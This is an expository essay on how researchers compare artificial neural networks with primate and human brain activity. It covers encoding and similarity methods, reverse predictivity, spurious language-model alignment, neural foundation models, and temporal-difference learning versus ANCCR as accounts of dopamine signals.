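Researchers first show the same stimuli to an animal and to a network. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys looked at 2,560 images, each showing one object pasted onto a natural background. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in a visual area called V4 and 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Both areas belong to the pathway primates use to recognise objects, with IT near the end. The researchers averaged each site's activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared to get one number per site for each image.

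Next, the researchers fit a regression from the network's units to each recording site:

predicted response = constant + Σ weight × unit activity

Researchers choose the weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded responses. When a layer has more units than there are images, the regression could match every response exactly, including the noise. They therefore usually use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and always test the result on images they left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to those images.

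Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. Researchers estimate this variability by showing some images repeatedly and checking how well the responses to one half of the repeats agree with the responses to the other half. Suppose 64% of the variance in a neuron's responses comes from differences between images and the rest is noise. The best possible correlation is then √0.64 = 0.8, which is the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.5 has reached 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, of the ceiling. It explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the total variance, which is 0.25 / 0.64, or about 0.39, of the variance that any model could explain. A paper could report this result as 63% or as 39%, so readers need to check which measure it uses.

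In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network trained on recordings from the primary visual cortex had an average correlation of 0.56 over 355 neurons, with a ceiling of 0.851. That is 66% of the ceiling, or 43% of the explainable variance. A linear model scored 0.008, so the network's extra processing greatly improved its predictions.

Ceilings also differ between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 networks with recordings from two monkeys shown the same 22,248 photographs. The median ceiling was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other, so a correlation of 0.5 would be 70% of the ceiling in the first and 60% in the second. The study also dropped sites that responded too inconsistently, which left 298 of the 576 in IT, so its scores describe only the more reliable half of those sites.

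The regression, which The Transmitter calls a "mapping model", is separate from the network. It can combine hundreds of the network's units to predict one neuron's activity, even if no single unit behaves like that neuron. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the units contains the information the neuron carries. The linear model's failure shows that this is a real achievement, but the network may have extracted the information by different steps from those the brain uses.

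### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids fitting weights. The researcher measures how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are, first in the brain and then in the network, and compares the two sets of differences. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Image | Activity of two neurons | Activity of three network units |
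|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog | 9, 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Car | 1, 8 | 5, 0, 3 |

The distance between the cat and the dog is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4, in the neurons and 1.0 in the network. The distance between the cat and the car is 10.8 in the neurons and 5.9 in the network, and between the dog and the car it is 9.4 and 5.5. Both systems respond similarly to the cat and the dog and very differently to the car, although they have different numbers of parts and no neuron corresponds to a particular unit. The same method can compare a monkey's brain activity with a person's, or electrode recordings with brain scans.

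Shape and texture go together in photographs of animals, which is as much a problem when comparing models with brain activity as it is in tests of behaviour. Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed in 2022 that when features coincide in a set of images, systems that respond to different features can still get high similarity scores.

### Does a better network still predict the brain better?

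In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Their best network accounted for about half the explainable variance in those responses, although they had not trained it on neural recordings. This was evidence for a theory of why IT responds as it does. If evolution shaped the primate visual system to recognise objects, a network trained to do the same may arrive at a similar solution.

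In 2018, DiCarlo's group turned this comparison into a competition by launching Brain-Score, a public ranking. In the 2019 version, a network's overall score was the mean of four scores, for predicting behaviour, activity in V4, activity in IT and the timing of neural responses. A network could therefore move up the ranking while getting worse at predicting activity in one of the areas.

The relationship Yamins had found soon weakened. In 2021, *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* compared eight networks, starting with AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 photo-labelling contest. A more flexible mapping improved the predictions of V4 and IT, but the newer, more accurate networks predicted them no better than the older ones. In 2023, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that networks had become worse at predicting IT as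 their accuracy on ImageNet improved. The following year, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that larger networks kept getting better at matching people's behaviour, while their match to neural recordings levelled off.

A likely reason is that a network has to learn some of the same features as a primate to recognise objects at all, but can then become more accurate in other ways. Adding a billion photographs to the training set, for example, may help it use patterns that no monkey uses. Good performance on a task is therefore useful evidence when one network can do the task and another cannot, but is of little help in judging which of two excellent networks is more like a brain.

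How well a network predicts brain activity also depends on what the monkey is doing. Many of the recordings come from monkeys that only had to keep their eyes still. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT less well when monkeys were performing a recognition task. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the networks were trained on recognition. The drop was largest between 170 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when signals have had time to travel back and forth between areas. Yet the responses recorded during the task, which the networks predicted less well, were better at predicting which images the monkeys would get right.

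Other evidence favours the networks. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes a July 2026 study by Lynn Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar, who taught animals and a network to identify the same objects. As the network improved, the changes in its activity closely paralleled those in the animals' brains. Predicting how a brain will change is harder than predicting a fixed set of responses. But other learning rules might produce the same change.

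### Foundation models of brain activity

The networks that Yamins compared with monkeys had learned to label pictures, and only the regression used brain data. Several groups now train large networks directly on brain recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), teams at Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and elsewhere are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

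Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex in *Nature* in 2025. They first trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching action films. They could then adapt it to a new mouse with much less data from that animal. Weiler calls the model a "digital twin" in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The model predicts how the recorded neurons will respond to new videos. It also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos.

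Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts human brain scans. Networks that Meta's researchers had already trained on video, sound and text feed into a transformer, which predicts activity across the cortex. The data came from 720 people, who spent more than 1,000 hours in scanners watching films, listening to podcasts and reading. Naveen A's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response on the cleanest recordings, or 16% of the variance before any correction for noise. The model predicted that average better than most individual participants' scans did. Each person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that the average smooths out, which makes this result less surprising.

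TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising steadily as the researchers added data. But the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds, so even a model that predicted the scans perfectly would leave out most of what individual cells do.

*Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, suggests why one model can learn from many animals. Neurons tend to be active in shared patterns, and these patterns are similar in different animals that perform the same behaviour, so researchers can recover much the same patterns from different samples of cells. A model's summary of each neuron's activity can also reflect real differences between cells. In work the essay describes, researchers used these summaries to identify which mouse visual area a neuron came from and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell.

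Yamins, however, asked whether a network trained only to recognise objects could predict IT responses. If it can, this supports the hypothesis that IT's job is recognition. A network trained on IT recordings that predicts those responses gives the researcher a good summary of them, but no hypothesis about what they are for.

### Predicting the network from the neurons

Sabine Muzellec and Kar, at York University in Toronto, asked whether neurons can also predict the activity of a network's units. Suppose a network has four units, A, B, C and D, whose activity varies independently from image to image. One neuron's response equals A and another's equals A + B, with no noise. The network predicts both neurons perfectly by giving C and D a weight of zero. In reverse, the first neuron gives A, and subtracting it from the second gives B, but neither neuron carries information about C or D. Forward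 prediction is therefore 100%, while reverse prediction averages 50% across the four units. Adding another hundred unrelated units would leave forward prediction at 100% but reduce reverse prediction to about 2%.

Their study, *Reverse Predictivity*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT's activity often contained units that this activity could not predict. Muzellec and Kar call these units "unique" and the well-predicted ones "common".

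Electrodes sample only a few hundred sites among millions of neurons, so other cells in IT might track C and D. To test this, Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, and the predictions worked about equally well in both directions. The small number of sites is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But some of the unique units could still correspond to neurons in another brain area, or to a rare kind of cell that the electrodes missed in both animals.

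The common units also seem to matter more for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that the units that could be predicted best from IT activity gave better predictions of how accurately people and monkeys could tell objects apart than the worst-predicted units did. In *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that making a network larger, or optimising it for a single task, improved forward prediction but worsened reverse prediction. Training on several tasks relevant to behaviour could improve both. Muzellec still considers artificial networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses about brain function and wants to use the reverse test to improve them.

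Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to improve the reverse score by changing how a network's activity varied. In any layer, some patterns of activity account for more of the variation between images than others. The researchers ranked these patterns from strongest to weakest and described how fast their variance falls with a number α:

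variance of pattern *i* ∝ 1 / *i*^α

If α is 1, the second pattern has half the variance of the first, and the tenth pattern has a tenth. Other researchers had found values of α near 1 in visual cortex. During training, Kostousov and colleagues penalised the network for departing from a chosen α, without using any neural data. With the highest values of α, IT's activity predicted 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%.

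They combined the forward score F and the reverse score R as 2FR / (F + R), which is low if either score is low. This combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. The researchers describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but if these rounded figures all describe the same networks, the formula implies that F fell from about 60% to about 33%. The activity also became concentrated in fewer patterns, which leaves less to predict from the neurons. The reverse score might therefore have improved because the network became simpler, without it becoming much more like IT.

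Prediction in both directions depends on how flexible a mapping the researcher allows. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Yamins and colleagues (2025) propose finding the most restrictive kind of mapping that still lets one animal's responses predict another's in the same brain area, then applying it to networks. They argue that accurate prediction and the search for the right mechanism therefore need not conflict. Their standard seems fairer than an arbitrary choice of regression, though two animals' brains may be alike in ways that a mapping between their responses does not detect.

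### Simple explanations for high scores

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, seemed to account for all the explainable variance in one data set. Models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. Even untrained transformers predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

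Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three data sets. They first examined how Schrimpf's team had split the data between fitting the regression and testing it. In one data set, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Schrimpf's team had assigned sentences to fitting or testing at random, so the second and fourth sentences of a passage might be used for fitting and the third for testing. Brain activity drifts slowly for reasons largely unrelated to the text, such as changes in alertness. A model can therefore predict the response to the third sentence from the responses to its neighbours without representing what any of the sentences mean.

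To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language, only about which sentences or words were close together in time. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three data sets. When they held out whole passages or stories, its score fell to zero, as it had to given its design. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but stayed above zero.

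They then tested whether simpler features could explain what remained. These were a word's or sentence's position in the text, the rate at which words arrived and, for the passages, a list of numbers for each word that ignores context. To measure the overlap, they calculated how much GPT2-XL added to the simple model:

share explained by the simple model = 1 − (both together − simple model) / GPT2-XL

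Suppose GPT2-XL explains 10% of the variance, the simple model 9% and the two together 10.5%. GPT2-XL adds only 1.5 points to the simple model, so the simple model accounts for the other 8.5 of GPT2-XL's 10 points, or 85%. In the real data, the simple model's share was over 85% for the passages, over 80% for single sentences and nearly 100% for stories. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained.

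The link with next-word prediction also disappeared when the researchers compared only models that take context into account. This removes much of the support these data sets had seemed to provide for a theory of how people understand language.

Hadidi and colleagues state the limits of this criticism. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other data sets had split the data at random, and larger studies with long stories often do find a link between next-word prediction and brain activity. Position in a sentence may also be relevant to comprehension and not just a confound. In one of the three data sets, activity at many electrodes rises as a sentence goes on, and other researchers have linked this rise to the reader putting the sentence's meaning together.

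Features of the stimuli can also allow a model to predict activity in a brain with very different abilities. Conwell et al. (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, gave language models the captions of 1,000 photographs and used the models' activity to predict how the visual cortex responded to the photographs themselves. The results followed a very similar pattern in four people and six macaques. Macaques cannot read or speak, so the language models' success cannot show that the visual cortex uses language. Captions and visual brain areas both reflect facts about the world, such as which objects tend to appear together, and this may be enough for the models to predict the brain activity.

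### Can the score identify the right model?

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers already understood. In 2023 Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung ran a similar test of the methods used to compare artificial networks with brains. They replaced the brain recordings with activity from an artificial network whose design they knew, then checked whether the standard scores identified networks with the same design. The success rate varied widely, depending on factors such as which images they used. A high score therefore did not reliably identify the right design, even without the complications of a living brain.

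Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* describes a related problem that Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist, encountered while studying decisions. She used flexible models that can adjust their own equations to fit neural data. Researchers usually choose the version that best predicts new recordings. In 2020 Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested this method on simulated data, where they knew the correct equations, and found that versions with false features could predict as well as the true one. They instead fitted models to two separate samples of data and trusted the features that appeared in both, because false features that come from noise should differ between samples.

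Choosing better stimuli may help more. A review by Kriegeskorte and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* (August 2026) covers methods for creating "controversial" stimuli, such as the digits he and Golan had used to make networks disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte says the approach can also work for other senses and in animal experiments.

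Suppose that in one model a neuron responds to an animal's outline, and in another it responds to fur. Both models might predict 20 spikes a second for a photograph of a cat, and testing more photographs like this would not show which model is better. Researchers can use an image generator to search for a picture for which the first model predicts 30 spikes a second and the second predicts 5. If the neuron then fires 28 times a second, that is strong evidence against the second model.

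This makes prediction a much stronger test, though the test only compares models researchers have thought of. Two models can also disagree about strange images that an animal would never encounter, and a model that fails on those may still be a good account of ordinary vision, just as Newton's mechanics remains a good account of a thrown ball.

### Experiments on the model instead of the animal

Defenders of these models argue that they are useful in practice even if their internal workings don't match the brain's. A mouse tires after watching films for a while, and most people will not spend days in a scanner. But a researcher can show an accurate model millions of images overnight, choose the most informative ones and test those on the animal.

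In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that should make particular neural sites in area V4 of monkeys respond as strongly as possible. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reports that these texture-like patterns produced firing rates 39% above the highest rate for natural images. A model that had only memorised typical responses would have had little chance of producing such images.

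Tolias's group has used its model of the mouse visual cortex to study how neurons connect. The researchers recorded from many neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, and colleagues later mapped the connections between these cells with an electron microscope. The recording session was too short to measure every cell's preferences directly, so the group used the model as a measuring instrument to estimate which visual features each cell prefers. Cells that prefer similar features were more likely to connect, even after accounting for the distance between them. The model supplied only the preferences, and it had already passed tests on new stimuli.

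Meta's researchers used TRIBE v2 to repeat classic brain-scanning experiments without new participants. When they gave it pictures of faces, places and words, it predicted activity in the areas that respond to each. It also identified Broca's region, an area involved in language. According to Naveen, the match was qualitative. Since neuroscientists already knew where these areas were, the test shows that the model can reproduce established findings. A prediction about an unknown area would be more valuable if somebody then checked it in people.

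Simulated damage is harder to interpret. A unit deep inside TRIBE v2 does not correspond to any particular piece of tissue, so removing it is not equivalent to a stroke. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, each simulated neuron corresponds to a real one, so silencing a simulated neuron predicts the effect of silencing its real counterpart. But *Connectomes* describes this kind of model as a twin of the wiring, run in a single state with assumed dynamics, whereas a living brain changes its state and its synapses. A model that is very good for one kind of experiment can therefore be useless for another.

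In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that nobody built language models to explain the brain, but proposes using them somewhat as biologists use flies or mice. Researchers can alter a model and see what changes. They can also make it a better stand-in for the brain by training it further on brain recordings, which is called brain-tuning. Biologists learn about people from mice despite many differences, and they have a reason to expect similar mechanisms because mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Language models have no such shared ancestry with people, so researchers have to establish each similarity from scratch.

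### Brunton and Mineault on prediction and the body

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Brunton, who studies how nervous systems control movement, and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who works on AI safety. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will help explain how brains work, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

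Brunton had argued in her contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that, because brains evolved together with bodies, the ultimate purpose of a nervous system is to coordinate movement. She wants modellers to take feedback, the mechanics of the particular body, and modularity seriously. Modularity lets researchers model different parts at different levels of detail and then connect the models. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes the same case and criticizes neuroscientists for often neglecting the body when they study "cognitive" functions.

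The usual encoding experiment leaves out the feedback from movement to vision. A monkey holds its eyes still while the experimenter chooses the next picture, whereas an animal outside the laboratory changes what it sees whenever it turns its head. The body's mechanics also matter, because the same signal from the brain will move a heavy limb less than a light one, and a springy tendon can produce some of the movement that a modeller might otherwise attribute to neurons.

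There is good evidence that movement affects even brain areas that researchers usually study without considering movement. In 2019 Simon Musall, Anne Churchland and colleagues found that when mice performed a decision task, much of the activity across their cortex followed fidgeting, whisking and other movements unrelated to the task. A model given only the stimulus would treat this activity as noise.

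Wang and Tolias's mouse model receives the animal's running speed, pupil size and eye position as well as the video, and uses them to adjust its predictions. But it takes these measurements as given and does not generate the movements itself, so it cannot predict where the animal will look next or how the new view will change the activity of the animal's neurons.

Mineault does not dismiss the body either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap he wrote with colleagues, recommends building digital twins with bodies, as well as detailed models of sensory systems. *Why neural foundation models work* discusses whether a network could in principle learn the body as another transformation, but suggests that this would take an impractical amount of data, because the transformation depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history.

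Whether a model needs a body probably depends on what it is supposed to explain. A model of the barn owl's delay lines can leave out its wings but must include the distance between its ears. A model of how the owl catches a mouse must include how its head and wings move. Brunton's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that one large model of recorded activity will explain everything a brain does, and weaker against models of a particular early step in perception.

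### From prediction to explanation

The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University expect self-supervised learning to transform neuroscience. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data, as a language model does with words, so nobody has to label the data by hand. But Serre and Pavlick worry about how researchers will use foundation models because, they argue, accurate predictions do not guarantee understanding. Unless researchers also connect the computations inside a model with the mechanisms that produce neural activity and thought, they will be explaining the brain with a model they do not understand either.

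A recent experiment with simulated planets shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the single law that produced its data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data they examined. The transformer had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits it knew.

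One network's failure does not show that every accurate predictor is a patchwork. But Vafa's team could recognise the patchwork because they knew Newton's law, and neuroscientists have no equivalent for the cortex and cannot be sure that one exists. The essay on foundation models contrasts Newton's laws, which can be used to explain to a child why pulling in the arms makes a spinning chair go faster, with models whose enormous number of parameters may never reduce to anything so simple. If brains have no short description, a large and partly opaque model might be the best account available, and the reason to want a simpler one would be human convenience.

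At least some parts of the brain seem to allow a shorter description. Benjamin Cowley, Jonathan Pillow, Matthew Smith and colleagues trained a large set of networks to predict how V4 neurons in macaques respond to images, then looked for the smallest network that made nearly the same predictions for each neuron. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports on the result, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In an earlier version of the paper, the compact models had about 5,000 times fewer adjustable values than the large set, with similar accuracy. The monkeys' neurons also responded as predicted to new images designed with the compact models.

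The compact models were small enough for the researchers to trace their steps. The models of different neurons began with similar filters and differed mainly in how they combined the results. One neuron responded to dots, and in its model the researchers found a short series of simple operations that could detect them. This is much closer to what Serre and Pavlick want than a high score, because it gives experimenters particular steps to look for. The monkey's cells might still detect dots in another way. The next test would be to record from the cells that supply the dot-detecting neuron and see whether they respond like the model's filters.

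## Have algorithms built for machines ever explained a brain system?

Cowley's compact models of visual neurons began with recordings from the brain, and the researchers later looked for computational steps in the models. Sutton and Barto, by contrast, developed temporal-difference learning for machines, drawing on studies of animal behaviour, and neuroscientists later noticed that the activity of certain brain cells seems to follow its central equation. It is probably the best example of a machine-learning algorithm that explains part of a brain. Grid cells, which seem to help animals keep track of where they are, once seemed to offer a second example, but that claim is now disputed.

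### The prediction error

A temporal-difference program keeps an estimate, called the value, of how much reward is still to come. From one moment to the next it computes:

prediction error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things turned out better than expected. The program then multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to the current value.

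Suppose a light comes on before each drop of juice, the juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the predicted value just before it stays at 0. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
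| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

As the program learns to predict the juice, the error when the juice arrives shrinks and the error grows at the light, which is now the first sign of juice. On the fourth trial the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared errors like these with recordings from monkeys. The cells they studied lie in the midbrain and release dopamine in areas involved in motivation and action. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they responded to the light instead of the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their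 firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light, with no signal in between to mark the time.

Schultz and colleagues already knew these results when they applied the equation, so the match was not a prediction. An effect called blocking provided a better test. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light before the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The equation explains this, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz tested blocking in monkeys, using pictures and juice. The monkeys' dopamine cells responded much less to a blocked picture than to a control picture that had come before juice just as often.

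The match is also quantitative. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The cells' responses closely followed the size of the error given by the equation at each step.

Negative errors fit the algorithm less well. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, pointed out that dopamine cells fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to fire less. A cell that normally fires five times a second could signal a positive error by firing twenty times a second, but it can only drop to zero for an equally large negative error. Niv and colleagues showed that this asymmetry would make the cells' average activity seem to climb before an uncertain reward, a pattern other researchers had interpreted as a separate signal of uncertainty.

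To produce a dip at the right moment, the model must also track how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable weight for every time step after the light, and acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain tracks time. Much of the later dispute about dopamine is about this part of the model, though the choice seemed harmless in 1997.

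### Switching the cells on and off

Recordings cannot show that animals learn from the bursts, because the bursts might only accompany learning. Researchers can now genetically alter dopamine cells so that light switches them on or off within a fraction of a second.

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues used this method to study blocking in rats. They activated the dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived, creating an error where there should have been none. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would otherwise have ignored. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues briefly silenced the cells at the time of a reward. The rats later responded less to the cues that had come before it, as if the reward had been a disappointment.

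The burst at the light could be an error signal, as the equation implies, or the prediction itself ("juice is coming"). Etienne Maes and colleagues tested which it was in 2020, using rats that had learned that a tone predicts food. Such rats can then learn about a new cue that comes before the tone, and according to the equation they learn this from the error at the start of the tone. The tone can also block learning about a new cue presented with it, and this depends on the tone's prediction. When the researchers silenced the dopamine cells at the start of the tone, the rats did not learn about the earlier cue, but the tone could still block learning about others, so the burst was working as an error signal.

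Other manipulations suggest that dopamine contributes to more kinds of learning than the equation describes. The simplest temporal-difference program stores a single number for each cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine cells while rats learned how events were related. The rats linked cues to the particular events that followed, even when those events were not rewarding, but the cues did not gain value of their own. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues reversed the usual order by giving the reward before the cue. Rats normally learn from this order too, but they did not when the researchers silenced their dopamine cells between the reward and the cue.

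In 2018, Gershman, Matthew Gardner and Schoenbaum proposed that dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world, including reward. Their proposal keeps the idea of a prediction error but drops the claim that the error concerns only value.

### Many predictions instead of one

A later advance in AI led to a new prediction about the same cells. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind had programs learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average, which made the programs better at video games.

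One way to learn a range is to have many predictors that react differently to good and bad news. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing the rest of the time. A predictor settles where its upward and downward changes cancel out:

value = rate for good news / (rate for good news + rate for bad news)

A predictor with equal learning rates settles at 0.5, the true average. An optimistic predictor, with a rate of 0.3 for rewards above its prediction and 0.1 for rewards below it, settles at 0.75. A pessimistic predictor, with the opposite rates, settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.6 then produces an error of −0.15 in the optimistic predictor and +0.35 in the pessimistic one.

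Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made of dopamine cells in mice. The mice received rewards of seven sizes, and the same medium-sized reward made some cells fire more than usual and others less. The more optimistic cells also reacted more strongly to rewards that were better than expected than to rewards that were worse, as the theory requires. Researchers had tended to treat differences between dopamine cells as noise, so the algorithm gave them a reason to look at the data again.

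*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar diversity in a frontal area of the primate brain. The cells also differed in how fast they learned from outcomes that were better or worse than expected, which is closer to the algorithm's mechanism than fixed differences in response. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues removed dopamine inputs to part of the mouse striatum, the main target of the midbrain dopamine cells. The striatum's information about the spread of rewards became disorganised, but its information about the average survived. This is good evidence that dopamine helps the brain represent a range of outcomes, although other learning rules might do the same.

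### A rival theory that works backwards

The most serious challenge to the prediction-error account came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They proposed that when a reward arrives, an animal looks back in memory for what came before it. Their model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), learns how often the cue came before a reward, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward will follow the cue:

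P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse gets 10 cues, each followed by a reward, and 10 more rewards without a cue. A cue comes before only half of the rewards, but rewards are twice as common as cues, so the formula gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what causes it.

The two theories agree about most of the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which they differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. Four of the tests were:

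| Experiment | Prediction-error account | ANCCR | Result in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water at random times, for mice that had never had it | Response shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | It grew |
| Permanent change in the delay between cue and reward, from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second cue during the wait for the first cue's reward | Dip below the baseline | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive response |
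| Two cues in a row, with dopamine cells silenced from the second cue until the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

All eleven results favoured ANCCR. The sugar water result is the hardest for the standard account to explain, because no drop should be more surprising than the first. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn to like it. The silencing experiment seems to conflict with the one by Maes and colleagues, but ANCCR can accommodate both, because it implies that silencing dopamine at a cue stops an animal from linking an earlier cue to that cue, but not from linking the earlier cue to a reward.

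Laboratories have disagreed about whether the error moves gradually from the reward back to the cue. It should do so in a program that divides the wait for a reward into several moments, because the first reward raises only the value of the last moment, the next reward also raises the value of the moment before it, and so on. Ryunosuke Amo, Uchida and colleagues reported this shift in mice in 2022, but Jeong and colleagues did not find it.

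Jeong and colleagues also acknowledged that another version of temporal-difference learning might fit their results. Researchers can choose how the model divides up time, and if there are no limits on that choice, the theory is unfalsifiable.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* that ANCCR also explained results in rats better than standard models did. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) then reported a result that ANCCR did not predict. Their team included Gershman and Uchida, who had both done much to develop the prediction-error account.

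Researchers taught mice that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. They then doubled the number of rewards by also giving water at other times. For some mice, the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour, C, came before it. A came before half of the rewards in both groups, so a rule that works backwards from rewards to the cues before them should predict the same response to A in both. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning began to lick less in response to A. Their dopamine response to A also fell much more than the other group's.

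Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the error at odour A is the difference between its value and the value just before it. If unannounced water raises that earlier value from 0 to 0.3, an error of 0.75 falls to 0.45. The explanation depends on how the mice track time between trials. A version of the model that assumed perfect timing wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. Qian and colleagues found an alternative that matched the results, and networks they trained with temporal-difference learning developed a similar way of tracking time without being given it. This makes their choice look less arbitrary, though they made it after seeing how the simpler versions failed.

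*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the commentary published alongside the study, concluded that the findings reaffirmed the prediction-error account. In January 2026, ANCCR's defenders suggested in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that mice might treat odours A and C as similar, since both came before water. In the announced group, some odour still came before every reward, which would protect what the mice had learned about odour A. This is plausible, but it gives ANCCR the same kind of flexibility that Jeong and colleagues had criticised in its rival.

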